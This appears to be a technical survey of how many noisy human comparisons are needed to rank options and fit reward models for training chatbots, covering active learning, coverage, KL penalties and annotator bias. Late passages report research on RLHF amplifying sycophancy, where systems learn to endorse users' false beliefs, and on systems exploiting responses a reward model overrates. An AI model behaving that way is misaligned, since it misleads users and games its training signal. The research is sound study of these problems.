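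The last term reflects the need to get every neighbouring pair right in the same ranking. We can think of x_i as option i's share of the total allowance for errors. If all the gaps are equal, the best shares are equal too, and the term contributes the factor log K familiar from sorting. If a few pairs are much harder than the rest, it is better to give them most of the allowance. Suppose two neighbours among ten meals have a gap of 0.01 and all the other neighbouring gaps are 0.2. The last term is then about 46,500 with equal shares and about 15,400 with the best shares.

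The proof can't just add the bounds for neighbouring pairs, because the cook might learn whether lasagne ranks above curry by comparing both with pie, and it is unclear how much those answers could help. Ren and colleagues therefore reduce the ranking task to two successively easier problems in which such indirect comparisons help less, and prove the bound for the easiest.

Their method matches the lower bound up to constant factors if distant options are at least as easy to compare as the options between them, and either δ is small or the gaps don't differ too widely. One can use the method without knowing whether these conditions hold.

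Knowing more about the gaps can reduce the number of comparisons. For instance, a cook who knows that all the gaps are equal can estimate the gap once and then use the method of Feige and colleagues for a known gap, which avoids the extra log log term for every option. Ren and colleagues also study an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which the guest picks one option from a larger set, with a probability equal to that option's share of the total weight. In the worst case, their lower bound for such questions is no lower than the one for pairs.

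### Naming the favourite from a whole menu

Suppose the cook shows the guest the same k dishes every time and hears only which one the guest likes best. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) ask how many such answers the cook needs to rank all k.

In their model, each dish has a fixed utility. Each time the cook asks, the guest's liking for a dish is its utility plus a new random error, and the guest names the dish with the highest total. The errors must come from a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Two distributions with this property are the normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model, and the Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to larger sets.

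The ranking may put two dishes in the wrong order only if their utilities differ by less than ε. Let V be an upper bound on the variance of the errors, and let P_min be the probability that the guest names the least popular dish. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cook needs on the order of

V log(1/δ) / (P_min ε²)

answers. If the guest ranked the whole menu every time instead, the bound would be of order V log(1/δ)/ε², without P_min.

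The proof uses two unpopular dishes whose utilities differ by ε, and a second instance in which those utilities are swapped. The guest's answer helps to show which of the two dishes is better only if it names one of them. This happens with probability about 2P_min, so the average evidence per answer is proportional to P_min.

Suppose the guest names each of two dishes from the full menu about 1% of the time, and would choose the better one 55% of the time if offered only those two. For δ = 0.05, the cook needs at least about 6,000 answers about the full menu to put the two dishes in the right order. If the cook could ask about the pair directly, the cook would need at least 133 answers.

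Alovisetti and colleagues also give a method that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The cook counts how often the guest names each dish and stops once every count is accurate to within a small fraction of its size. This takes longest for the least popular dish. The cook must know V but not the exact error distribution, because log-concavity alone guarantees that a difference in utility produces a large enough ratio between the probabilities of naming two dishes.

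In 2019, Aadirupa Saha and Aditya Gopalan obtained a rate of order k/ε² for the Bradley-Terry case, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on P_min. They measured mistakes by the difference between the dishes' weights instead of their utilities. Suppose the favourite has a weight of 1 and two unpopular dishes have weights of 0.0122 and 0.01. These two weights differ by only 0.0022, so the cook may leave the two dishes in the wrong order for any ε above that. But their utilities differ by 0.2, so the newer standard requires the right order for any ε up to 0.2. If all the dishes are about equally popular, P_min is close to 1/k and the two rates have the same order.

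The questions also differ, because Saha and Gopalan's learner can choose which options to show, while Alovisetti and colleagues' cook has to show the whole menu every time. They leave open how many questions the cook would save by choosing a smaller menu each time.

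## What do the bounds say about training AI systems on human preferences?

Developers use noisy comparisons to teach chatbots which responses people prefer. They give a language model a prompt, such as a request for a lasagne recipe, collect two responses, and ask a person to choose the better one. They then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the response's score. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into choice probabilities, and the developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that get high scores. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that large, high-quality sets of comparisons can be expensive and slow to collect, so it matters how many comparisons the reward model needs.

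### Sharing information between responses

Training AI systems on human preferences would be infeasible if the number of comparisons needed grew with the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible responses of 100 words.

Theorists therefore usually describe each response by d numbers, called features, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. (The notation d(a, b) still means the KL divergence.) The learner knows the features and has to find the d weights. These are the same for every response, so an answer about two lasagne recipes can also help predict a choice between two curry recipes. For a language model, the features can be the numbers the network computes just before its final layer.

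Suppose the only feature is length. A pool of 1,000 responses has 499,500 pairs, but the learner only has to learn whether people prefer longer or shorter responses. The most informative question compares the longest response with the shortest. If people choose the longer one 75% of the time, the lower bound for δ = 0.05 is about 20 questions, the same as for a single pair with an unknown noise rate. By contrast, ranking 1,000 unrelated options takes at least 42,900 questions, even with a known noise rate of 1/4.

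In this example, two responses of almost equal length are nearly tied, but deciding between them requires no extra comparisons. A near-tie is hard to decide only if comparisons of other pairs don't settle it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a related result by Pukdee and colleagues, in which the number of comparisons needed depends on the margins between scores and on how well the compared pairs connect the responses.

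### Getting every pair right

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies a learner with a fixed pool of response pairs, none of which is an exact tie. The learner chooses which pair to ask about next and may repeat questions. It must then output weights that, with probability at least 1 − δ, correctly predict the preferred response in every pair.

Their lower bound is the max-min bound from the theory of adaptive questions, with alternatives taken from this model. An alternative is any other set of weights that reverses the preference in at least one pair. This gives

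E[τ] ≥ T* · log(1/(2.4δ)),

where 1/T* is again the evidence per question under the best division. In the length example, the hardest alternative has a weight of almost zero, so T* is 1/0.131, or 7.6.

In general T* has no simple formula, which makes it hard to design a method around it. Zhao and Jun instead use a quantity based on standard errors, which we can call V*. (They write it as ρ*, but it has nothing to do with the noise rate.) Let g_z be the true score difference in pair z. After t questions, the learner's estimate of that difference has a standard error of about √(v_z/t), where v_z depends on how the learner divides the questions. The learner can trust the sign of the estimate only once t is well above v_z/g_z². The best division makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible:

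V* = min over divisions of max over pairs z of v_z / g_z².

In the length example, V* is 4.4. The ratio is the same for every pair, because halving the difference in length halves both the score difference and the standard error.

The two quantities are close unless some answers are almost certain. Let p be the probability of the preferred answer in the most one-sided pair. Zhao and Jun prove that

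T* ≥ 8p(1 − p) · V*.

The proof takes the pair with the largest ratio and shifts the weights just far enough to reverse that pair's order, in a direction chosen to produce little evidence. If a shift changes a pair's score difference by x, each answer about that pair supplies at most x²/8 of evidence. The average evidence per answer over all pairs is then at most 1/(8p(1 − p)V*), however the learner divides its comparisons among the pairs.

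With p = 3/4, the inequality is T* ≥ 1.5V*. In the length example, this means T* is at least 6.6, fairly close to its true value of 7.6. With p = 0.99, V* could be up to 12.6 times as large as T*, so the inequality is much weaker when some preferences are nearly unanimous.

### What the guarantee leaves in

Zhao and Jun give a method whose guarantee has a leading term of V* times logarithmic factors. The learner first gets a rough estimate of the weights. In each of the following rounds, it divides the questions according to its current estimate and drops each pair whose sign has become clear. It then repeats all the questions from these rounds and fits the final weights to the new answers alone. The repetition is necessary because the formula for the confidence intervals is valid only if the learner chose the questions without seeing the answers used in the formula.

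The other terms in the guarantee can be far larger than the leading one. For 100 pairs with 15 features, score differences of up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for the preliminary phase alone requires more than six million questions. That number grows with the square of log(1/δ), so the V* term dominates when near-ties make the problem hard, but not when δ is tiny. The guarantee therefore matches the lower bound in a narrower sense than Track-and-Stop does, since Track-and-Stop reaches its bound as δ goes to zero.

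### One near-tie among clear preferences

The advantage of V* over more traditional criteria appears in an example with d pairs. Each pair has its own feature, so answers about one pair give no information about the others. The score difference is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε.

Many existing methods select the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. In this example, this rule spreads the questions almost evenly across pairs. The near-tie needs on the order of 1/ε² answers, and the other pairs get about as many, so the total is of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

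Zhao and Jun's second method is a greedy rule that also considers how far each estimate is from zero. The learner takes the half-width of each pair's confidence interval, subtracts that distance, and asks about the pair with the largest result. Once an interval excludes zero, the result is negative, and the learner moves on to pairs whose intervals still contain zero. This reduces the total number of comparisons to order d + 1/ε², again up to logarithmic factors.

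With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, people choose the better response about 73% of the time in the clear pairs and 52.5% of the time in the near-tie. For δ = 0.05, any method needs at least 24 answers about each clear pair and 2,120 about the near-tie, or about 4,490 in total. The rule based on uncertainty alone asks about the near-tie slightly less often than the other pairs, because uncertainty about a score difference shrinks fastest when people are almost evenly split. With this rule, the learner has asked roughly 269,000 questions in total by the time the near-tie has had 2,120 answers.

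The greedy rule needs no preliminary phase and is easy to compute, but Zhao and Jun prove how many questions it needs for this example only.

### Tests on recorded and artificial preferences

A test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's published dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. A small language model, Gemma 2, supplied the features, and only the weights on those features changed during learning. The learner requested labels (recorded answers) in batches of 50. Over 50 runs with different random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five other selection rules, including random selection.

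Of the other rules, D-optimal design, which chooses questions to shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights, did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the pair with the smallest estimated score difference, started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule.

In a second test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives in both evaluations at each of three labelling budgets. Some differences were within the margin of error, and the advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

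Unlike in the theory, a learner in these tests can't average out the noise by repeating a question, because the dataset has only one recorded choice per pair. Predicting more of the held-out choices is also an easier goal than getting every pair right.

A test on artificial data was closer to the theory. Zhao and Jun created 100 pairs described by 15 features. The score differences were between 0.61 and 1 for 60 pairs and between about 0.045 and 0.09 for the other 40. They counted the pairs whose estimated difference was far enough from zero, given its estimated uncertainty, to determine its sign. A practical version of their first method, with a preliminary phase of only 75 questions, did better than all five alternatives at about 10,000 questions and at 20,000. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept selecting the 40 pairs with small differences, which all shared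 one direction in feature space, and so learned little about the others.

All these methods treat the features as fixed, but developers usually train the whole network when they fit a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods for choosing comparisons often replace the reward model with a local approximation, and that how well this approximation works for deep networks is not yet well understood.

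### Data collected in advance

Developers often have to work with existing comparisons. They can't request more comparisons of the responses they are unsure of, and the most useful responses may rarely appear in the data.

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with an excellent recipe once in a thousand attempts, and people prefer that recipe to a typical response 75% of the time. If the developers could ask about the recipe directly, they would need at least about 20 comparisons to show that it is better than typical. In a dataset where each comparison uses two random responses from the model, the recipe appears in only about one comparison in 500. The average evidence per comparison is therefore 500 times smaller, and the dataset needs at least about 10,100 comparisons. Ranking unpopular dishes from choices among a whole menu required many choices for the same reason.

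Coverage is how well a dataset represents the responses that matter. Without it, the standard way of fitting a reward model can fail. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a system that always gives the response with the highest estimated score. For every dataset size n, they find instances where the system's average loss in true score is at least 0.1. A response that appears in very few comparisons can by chance get an estimated score that is much too high, and a system that picks the highest estimate tends to pick such responses.

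A cautious version avoids this by lowering the estimated scores of poorly represented responses. Under a coverage assumption, its loss is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), which is the best possible order. Reducing the loss to ε therefore takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that depends on coverage. The learner receives comparisons between random responses from a base model and has to estimate the weights of a target system, the one developers would get by training on the true scores. The coverage coefficient C measures how much more the features vary among the target's responses than among the base model's. It is at most the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same response. In the worst case, every method needs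 on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, ignoring the dependence on d.

In the hard case, the base model gives the same response to a prompt almost every time, while the target model gives d responses about equally often. Most comparisons in the dataset therefore pair the common response with itself. The coefficient C grows like e^R, where R is the maximum distance between the two models' weights, so R = 10 gives a C of about 22,000. The proof compares many instances at once, as Fano's inequality does, because the learner has to estimate the scores of many rare responses.

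Developers can need far fewer comparisons if they collect them in several rounds, each with new responses from the latest version of the system. Each round moves the system closer to the target, which makes its responses more relevant and the next round more informative. Kim and colleagues show that the total number of comparisons is then of order C log(1/ε), if each round is large enough.

This logarithmic growth can't continue for arbitrarily small ε. If two sets of weights give score differences that are never more than ε apart, each answer gives at most ε²/8 of evidence about which set is true, whatever responses people compare. With δ = 0.05, telling the two apart takes at least 21/ε² answers. For very small errors, the total must therefore grow like 1/ε² even with fresh responses, though fresh responses can remove the factor C from this growth.

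Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a large reduction of this kind in the number of comparisons needed. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters, updating it and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model performed as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons between responses from the initial model. A larger reward model, trained on human choices, supplied the answers in place of people.

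The tenfold saving comes only partly from better questions. Asghari and colleagues also used fresh responses throughout and added a small constant to the training signal, which kept performance from collapsing. They expect a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, based on extrapolation.

### Why a penalty can reduce the number of comparisons

Developers rarely train a system to maximize the score alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the system before this stage of training. The system then maximizes

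expected score − (1/η) · KL(trained system, reference model),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty.

The lower bounds use KL divergence to compare people's answers in two possible states of the world. The KL penalty instead compares the responses that two AI systems would write, and developers choose its weight.

For ordinary reward maximization, reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that order 1/ε is enough when the shortfall is measured on the penalized objective. An example with two responses that the reference model gives equally often shows why. Suppose the first truly scores g higher, but the reward model scores it g lower. Without a penalty, the system always gives the worse response and loses g. With the penalty, the best system multiplies each response's reference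 probability by e^(η × score) and rescales the results, so a small error in the scores changes the probabilities only a little. The shortfall on the penalized objective is then g · tanh(ηg/2).

| Penalty | Shortfall for g = 0.1 | Shortfall for g = 0.05 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (η = 1) | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 4.0 times |
| Medium (η = 10) | 0.046 | 0.012 | 3.8 times |
| Weak (η = 100) | 0.100 | 0.049 | 2.0 times |
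| None | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2.0 times |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons, n, halves the typical error in the scores. This cuts the shortfall to a quarter with a strong penalty (a rate of 1/n), but only to a half without a penalty (a rate of 1/√n).

The table also shows that a weak penalty makes almost no difference at these error sizes. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows where the penalty starts to matter, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that observes noisy scores directly. With S prompts, A possible responses and coverage coefficient C, the learner needs on the order of ηSAC/ε samples if ε is below about 1/η, and SAC/ε² if it is above, with matching lower bounds in both cases. The hard instances for a strong penalty have many responses with unknown scores, because the learner has to estimate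 nearly all of them to get the probabilities right. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of the same form, ηK/ε for K options, for a learner that chooses its own samples.

The penalty also makes the cautious scoring of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao unnecessary. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the best penalized system never gives a response more than e^η times as often as the reference model does. It can't concentrate on a response that the reference model almost never gives, so overestimating that response's score does limited damage. Wu and colleagues can therefore use the estimated scores without adjusting them. In their simulations with six options and η = 1, this did about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertain options.

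But their guarantee becomes very loose as the penalty weakens. For the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons includes a factor of 6η · e^(2η + 1), which is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a different factor, which measures how complex the possible reward models are, from guarantees for learners that collect data as they go. Its guarantee for the simple method still requires a sufficiently strong penalty.

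The penalty lowers the rate by changing the goal, not by making people's preferences easier to learn. Under the new goal, similarity to the reference model is valuable in itself, and small errors in the scores do little harm.

Even fewer comparisons can be enough if the goal is only for the response with the highest estimated score to be the truly best one. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that if the best response to every prompt leads by at least a fixed margin, order log(1/ε) comparisons suffice for an expected loss of ε, even with data collected in advance. This is the familiar log(1/δ) in another form, because the expected loss is at most the probability of picking a wrong response times the largest possible loss. The constant can be very large if the margin is small.

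### What an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee

These results all concern the scores or an objective computed from them. None shows that a more accurate reward model leads to a better-behaved system, and Zhao and Jun call the link between the two an open question.

Training depends on the size of score differences as well as their signs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a reward model with 100% accuracy, meaning it puts every pair of responses in the right order, can make training arbitrarily slow. The system learns by comparing the scores of responses it is likely to write, so if the variance of those scores is close to zero, it gets almost no signal about which way to change.

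They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the "true" score. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table gives the properties of four of the reward functions, adjusted to a common scale.

| Reward function | Variance on the system's responses | Accuracy on the system's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
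|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the system's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True score, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true score more than training on the true score did. After one pass, the increase in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the system's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and unhelpful, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

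Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. With an imperfect reward model, the true score eventually levels off and may fall as the system finds responses that the reward model overrates. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the early increase in true score better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a bound on the number of comparisons can't be used to determine which reward model will work best if it ignores the system being trained.

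Accuracy is enough for one simpler use of a reward model, in which developers leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of these responses. But "best" here refers to the scores that the theory assumes underlie people's answers, and annotators who disagree or share a bias may not fit that assumption.

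## What if human answers are not independent errors at a fixed rate?

Nearly every bound so far assumes that errors are independent and that all the answers reflect a single preference. But a person may repeat the same mistake, a whole group may share one, and two people who both report their preferences accurately may want different things.

### When a person repeats the same mistake

Suppose that, with probability ρ, the guest has mixed up the names of lasagne and curry, and so gives the same wrong answer however often the cook asks. The cook effectively hears one answer. Let α be the probability that the cook announces lasagne after hearing "lasagne", and β the probability of doing so after hearing "curry". If the guest prefers lasagne, the cook is wrong with probability

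(1 − ρ)(1 − α) + ρ(1 − β),

and if the guest prefers curry, with probability

ρα + (1 − ρ)β.

The two error probabilities add up to 1 − (1 − 2ρ)(α − β). Since α − β is at most 1, the sum is at least 2ρ, so the cook is wrong with probability at least ρ for one of the two guests. A single question achieves ρ, and more questions can't improve on it. The change-of-measure lemma gives the same lower bound. Repeated answers add nothing to the log-likelihood ratio, so the divergence of the whole record stays at d(ρ, 1 − ρ), which is less than the d(δ, 1 − δ) the lemma requires whenever δ is below ρ.

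Most people probably make both kinds of error. Suppose the guest has a 10% chance of being confused about the pair and also makes independent slips in 18.75% of answers. Each answer still has a 25% chance of being wrong. A cook who treats every error as a slip and waits for a lead of three expects to be wrong 3.6% of the time. The actual error rate is 11%, and asking more questions can't bring it below 10%.

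Asking about other dishes doesn't remove the floor either. Swapping the top two of ten dishes changes the favourite but reverses the order of only one pair, so when errors are fully persistent, the cook names the wrong favourite with probability at least ρ for some guest. Getting a full ranking right is much harder. Even if the cook knew which two dishes held places 1 and 2, which two held places 3 and 4, and so on, the order within each of those five pairs would depend on one answer. At ρ = 1/4, the cook would get all five right 24% of the time. With 100 dishes, the chance of getting all 50 pairs right is below one in a million.

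The cook can still find a ranking that is nearly right. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) study the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers when each pair can be compared only once. With high probability, the distances of all K items from their true places add up to order K, and no item is more than order log K places away. A typical item is therefore off by a bounded number of places, however long the ranking. For a fixed noise rate, order K log K comparisons are enough, the same order as for an exact ranking when questions can be repeated.

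The proof bounds the probability that a ranking far from the truth fits the answers best. A wrong ranking can fit as well as the true one only if the guest erred on at least half of the pairs it reverses. For m reversed pairs, this has probability at most e^(−2mΔ²). There are many rankings far from the truth, but each reverses so many pairs that even their combined probability of fitting as well as the true one is small. The best-fitting ranking is therefore likely to be close to the truth.

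*Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) reports matching lower bounds, so no method can improve on either order. A rough calculation suggests where the log K comes from. At ρ = 1/4, the guest has a 1 in 1,024 chance of wrongly ranking a given dish below all five dishes just beneath it. Among 1,000 dishes, this happens about once, and the answers then make that dish look five places worse than it is.

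Finding the best-fitting ranking can also take a lot of computation. According to Geissmann and colleagues, the guarantee for Braverman and Mossel's algorithm allows a running time of K to a power of about 28 million at ρ = 1/4. Their own method achieves the same accuracy in order K log K time, but they prove this only for noise rates below 1/16. A nearly correct ranking is also not enough for some tasks, such as round-robin allocation, where Li and colleagues see no hope of a reasonable success rate if errors are persistent.

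### When everyone makes the same mistake

Asking more people helps correct a persistent error if different people make different mistakes, but not if they share a strong enough bias. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but B is longer, and everyone unconsciously adds 0.6 to B's score for length. Then 60% of people choose B. A majority vote picks the wrong response 73% of the time with nine people, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

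A sequential test fails in the same way. A learner who believes that ρ = 0.4 and stops at a lead of eight expects an error probability below 5%. Here the test picks B 96% of the time, after the same average of 37 questions. The learner can't detect the failure from the answers, because they look the same as they would if B were truly better and people made ordinary errors. The divergence between the two instances is zero, so no method can have an error probability below 1/2 on both, whatever the number of questions.

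*BA-DPO* (2026) separates annotators' biases into a shared average and each person's deviation from it. The shared bias depends only on the prompt and the response, so a reward model can absorb it completely, and more data only makes the model's estimate of the true score plus that bias more precise. The model can't absorb the personal deviations this way if its input is only the prompt and the response, because that input doesn't identify the annotator. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves, for a standard training algorithm, that averaging over more samples during training also leaves a systematic reward bias in place, though it reduces the variance of the training signal.

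Training can also amplify the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study systems that learn to endorse users' false beliefs. Suppose that half of a system's responses to a mistaken user agree with the mistake, and that annotators' preference for agreement raises the score of each by 0.4. With the KL penalty described earlier, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.4η), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The share of agreeing responses rises from 50% to 60% at η = 1, 88% at η = 5 and 98% at η = 10. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, but developers can't identify the agreeing responses from the comparisons alone.

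Some shared biases are easy to remove. If people tend to choose whichever response comes first, showing the pair in random order turns the bias into ordinary noise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this tendency in about 40,000 comparisons, where the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first response) to 3 (second response). Length is harder to randomize, because a longer response usually differs in content too.

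### When people want different things

Now suppose that 55% of guests prefer lasagne, 45% prefer curry, and all of them answer correctly. If the cook asks a new, randomly chosen guest each time, the answers have the same distribution as those of one guest with a noise rate of 0.45, so the bounds for a single pair still apply. For δ = 0.05, a cook who doesn't know the split needs at least 529 questions. The cook learns only that most guests prefer lasagne, and it is still the wrong dish for the other 45%.

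With three or more dishes, the majority's preferences may not form a consistent order. Suppose a third of the guests rank the dishes lasagne, curry, pie; another third rank them curry, pie, lasagne; and the rest rank them pie, lasagne, curry. Then two thirds of the guests prefer lasagne to curry, two thirds prefer curry to pie, and two thirds prefer pie to lasagne. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each guest's ranking is consistent, so there is no group ranking for the cook to find and the bounds for sorting don't apply.

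Much of the disagreement in chatbot data seems to be of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. People disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In a sample of these disagreements, differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and errors that some annotators may have missed or judged less serious played a part in 14% and 24%. For one prompt, which asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", the choice between two poems was mostly a matter of taste.

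Standard reward models don't capture these divisions. Developers often keep only the majority's answer for each pair, which records a 55–45 split the same way as a unanimous choice. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual answer. The researchers propose models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, which lets developers identify the divisive pairs.

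### From agreement to a noise rate

To apply the bounds to human data, we need a value for ρ. If two annotators err independently at rate ρ, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

ρ² + (1 − ρ)².

Solving for the noise rate ρ gives (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the agreement rate. For example, 73% agreement implies a noise rate of about 0.16.

Recent measurements of agreement vary widely. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of annotators agreed 56% of the time, barely above chance. In *GDPval* (2025), experts comparing work from their own occupation agreed 71% of the time. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement on responses from two language models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their own judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they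 preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The table converts these figures and gives the lower bound for one pair when the noise rate is unknown.

| Source | Judgment | Agreement | Implied ρ | Lower bound, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | 56% | 0.33 | 43 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot responses, same person twice | 68% | 0.20 | 14 |
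| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | 0.18 | 12 |
| *TaP* | Chatbot responses | about 80% | 0.11 | 8 |

Even the smaller numbers of answers can take a lot of expert time. Each comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour on average, so twelve answers about one pair would take more than twelve hours.

The implied rates are rough, partly because some of the studies allowed ties, which the formula doesn't account for. They also mix error with disagreement. Annotators who never err but split 84–16 on every pair would also agree 73% of the time, and one answer from each person isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

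Asking the same people twice helps to separate slips from differences of opinion. Suppose annotators agree with one another 73% of the time and with themselves 80% of the time. The 80% self-agreement implies a slip rate of 11%. About 6% of annotators must also hold the minority view on each pair to bring agreement between people down to 73%. But this calculation can't distinguish a persistent mistake from an opinion. A shared bias can also raise agreement and so lower the implied noise rate. If everyone chose the longer response every time, the formula would give ρ = 0.

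The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose half of the pairs are obvious and people choose at random on the rest. Two people would then agree 75% of the time, which would imply ρ = 0.15 if every pair had the same error rate, but the average error rate is actually 25%. Collecting more answers per pair wouldn't reduce the errors, because one answer is enough for an obvious pair and the answers to the rest are random.

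Filtering the data makes agreement look higher. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they first kept only the three most similar annotations of each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. They report 0.88 for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, after similar filtering. Zhang and colleagues kept all the HelpSteer2 annotations, inferred preferences from separate ratings of the two responses, and got 0.39.

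Filtering out unreliable people may also change which answer wins. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. If inconsistency were only symmetric noise, the two groups should have had similar averages. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

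They also argue that some answers don't reflect any preference. On three occasions, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. If a person has no preference between two such greetings, asking for more answers is pointless. However, these examples are ratings rather than pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two responses is clearly better.

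### Lower bounds for biased answers

Learning can still be possible if the bias is smaller than the gap. Suppose 55% of unbiased answers would favour lasagne, but an unknown bias can shift this share by up to four percentage points. In the worst case, the cook sees a 51–49 split. The gap falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the lower bound for δ = 0.05 rises from 529 questions to about 13,250. If the bias can reach five points, the answers may split 50–50 whichever dish people prefer, and no method can reliably tell which one they prefer.

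Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a similar problem for a system that learns while it acts. In each of K episodes, the system produces a result, and M sources compare it with the result of a fixed reference system. The sources may be people or other AI models. Each source's answer probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, as long as the differences add up to at most ω over all the episodes. The regret of an episode is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference, compared with the best possible system. Up to logarithmic factors, every method has a total regret, in the worst case, of at least order

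max(√(K/M), ω),

capped at K, the largest possible regret.

The first term holds even if all the sources are unbiased. In Shi and colleagues' construction, one action is slightly better than several equal ones, and the learner doesn't know which. M answers per episode provide M times as much evidence, so the smallest advantage the learner can detect shrinks like 1/√M.

The second term comes from an example with two actions, one of which beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2. Every source answers with a fair coin toss, so the answers don't reveal which action is better, no matter how many sources there are. The coin's probability differs from the ideal one only when the learner picks the better action, and then by ω/K, so the differences never add up to more than ω. Averaged over the two possibilities for which action is better, the learner picks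 the worse one half the time, for a regret of ω/2.

If the bias is a constant one percentage point, ω is 0.01K. With four sources, and ignoring constants, √(K/M) and ω are equal at 2,500 episodes. At a million episodes, √(K/M) is 500 and ω is 10,000. The average regret per episode then stops falling, however long the system learns. For it to approach zero in every case the budget allows, ω must grow more slowly than K, so the sources must become less biased on average.

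Shi and colleagues give a method for K episodes and M sources whose regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features, when the environment's dynamics are known. It gives less weight to episodes where its estimates are uncertain, which keeps bias from building up there. Treating the answers as unbiased can lead to regret of order ω√K. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 10, the first expression equals 60 and the second equals 1,000. However, the method needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the comparisons alone may not provide one.

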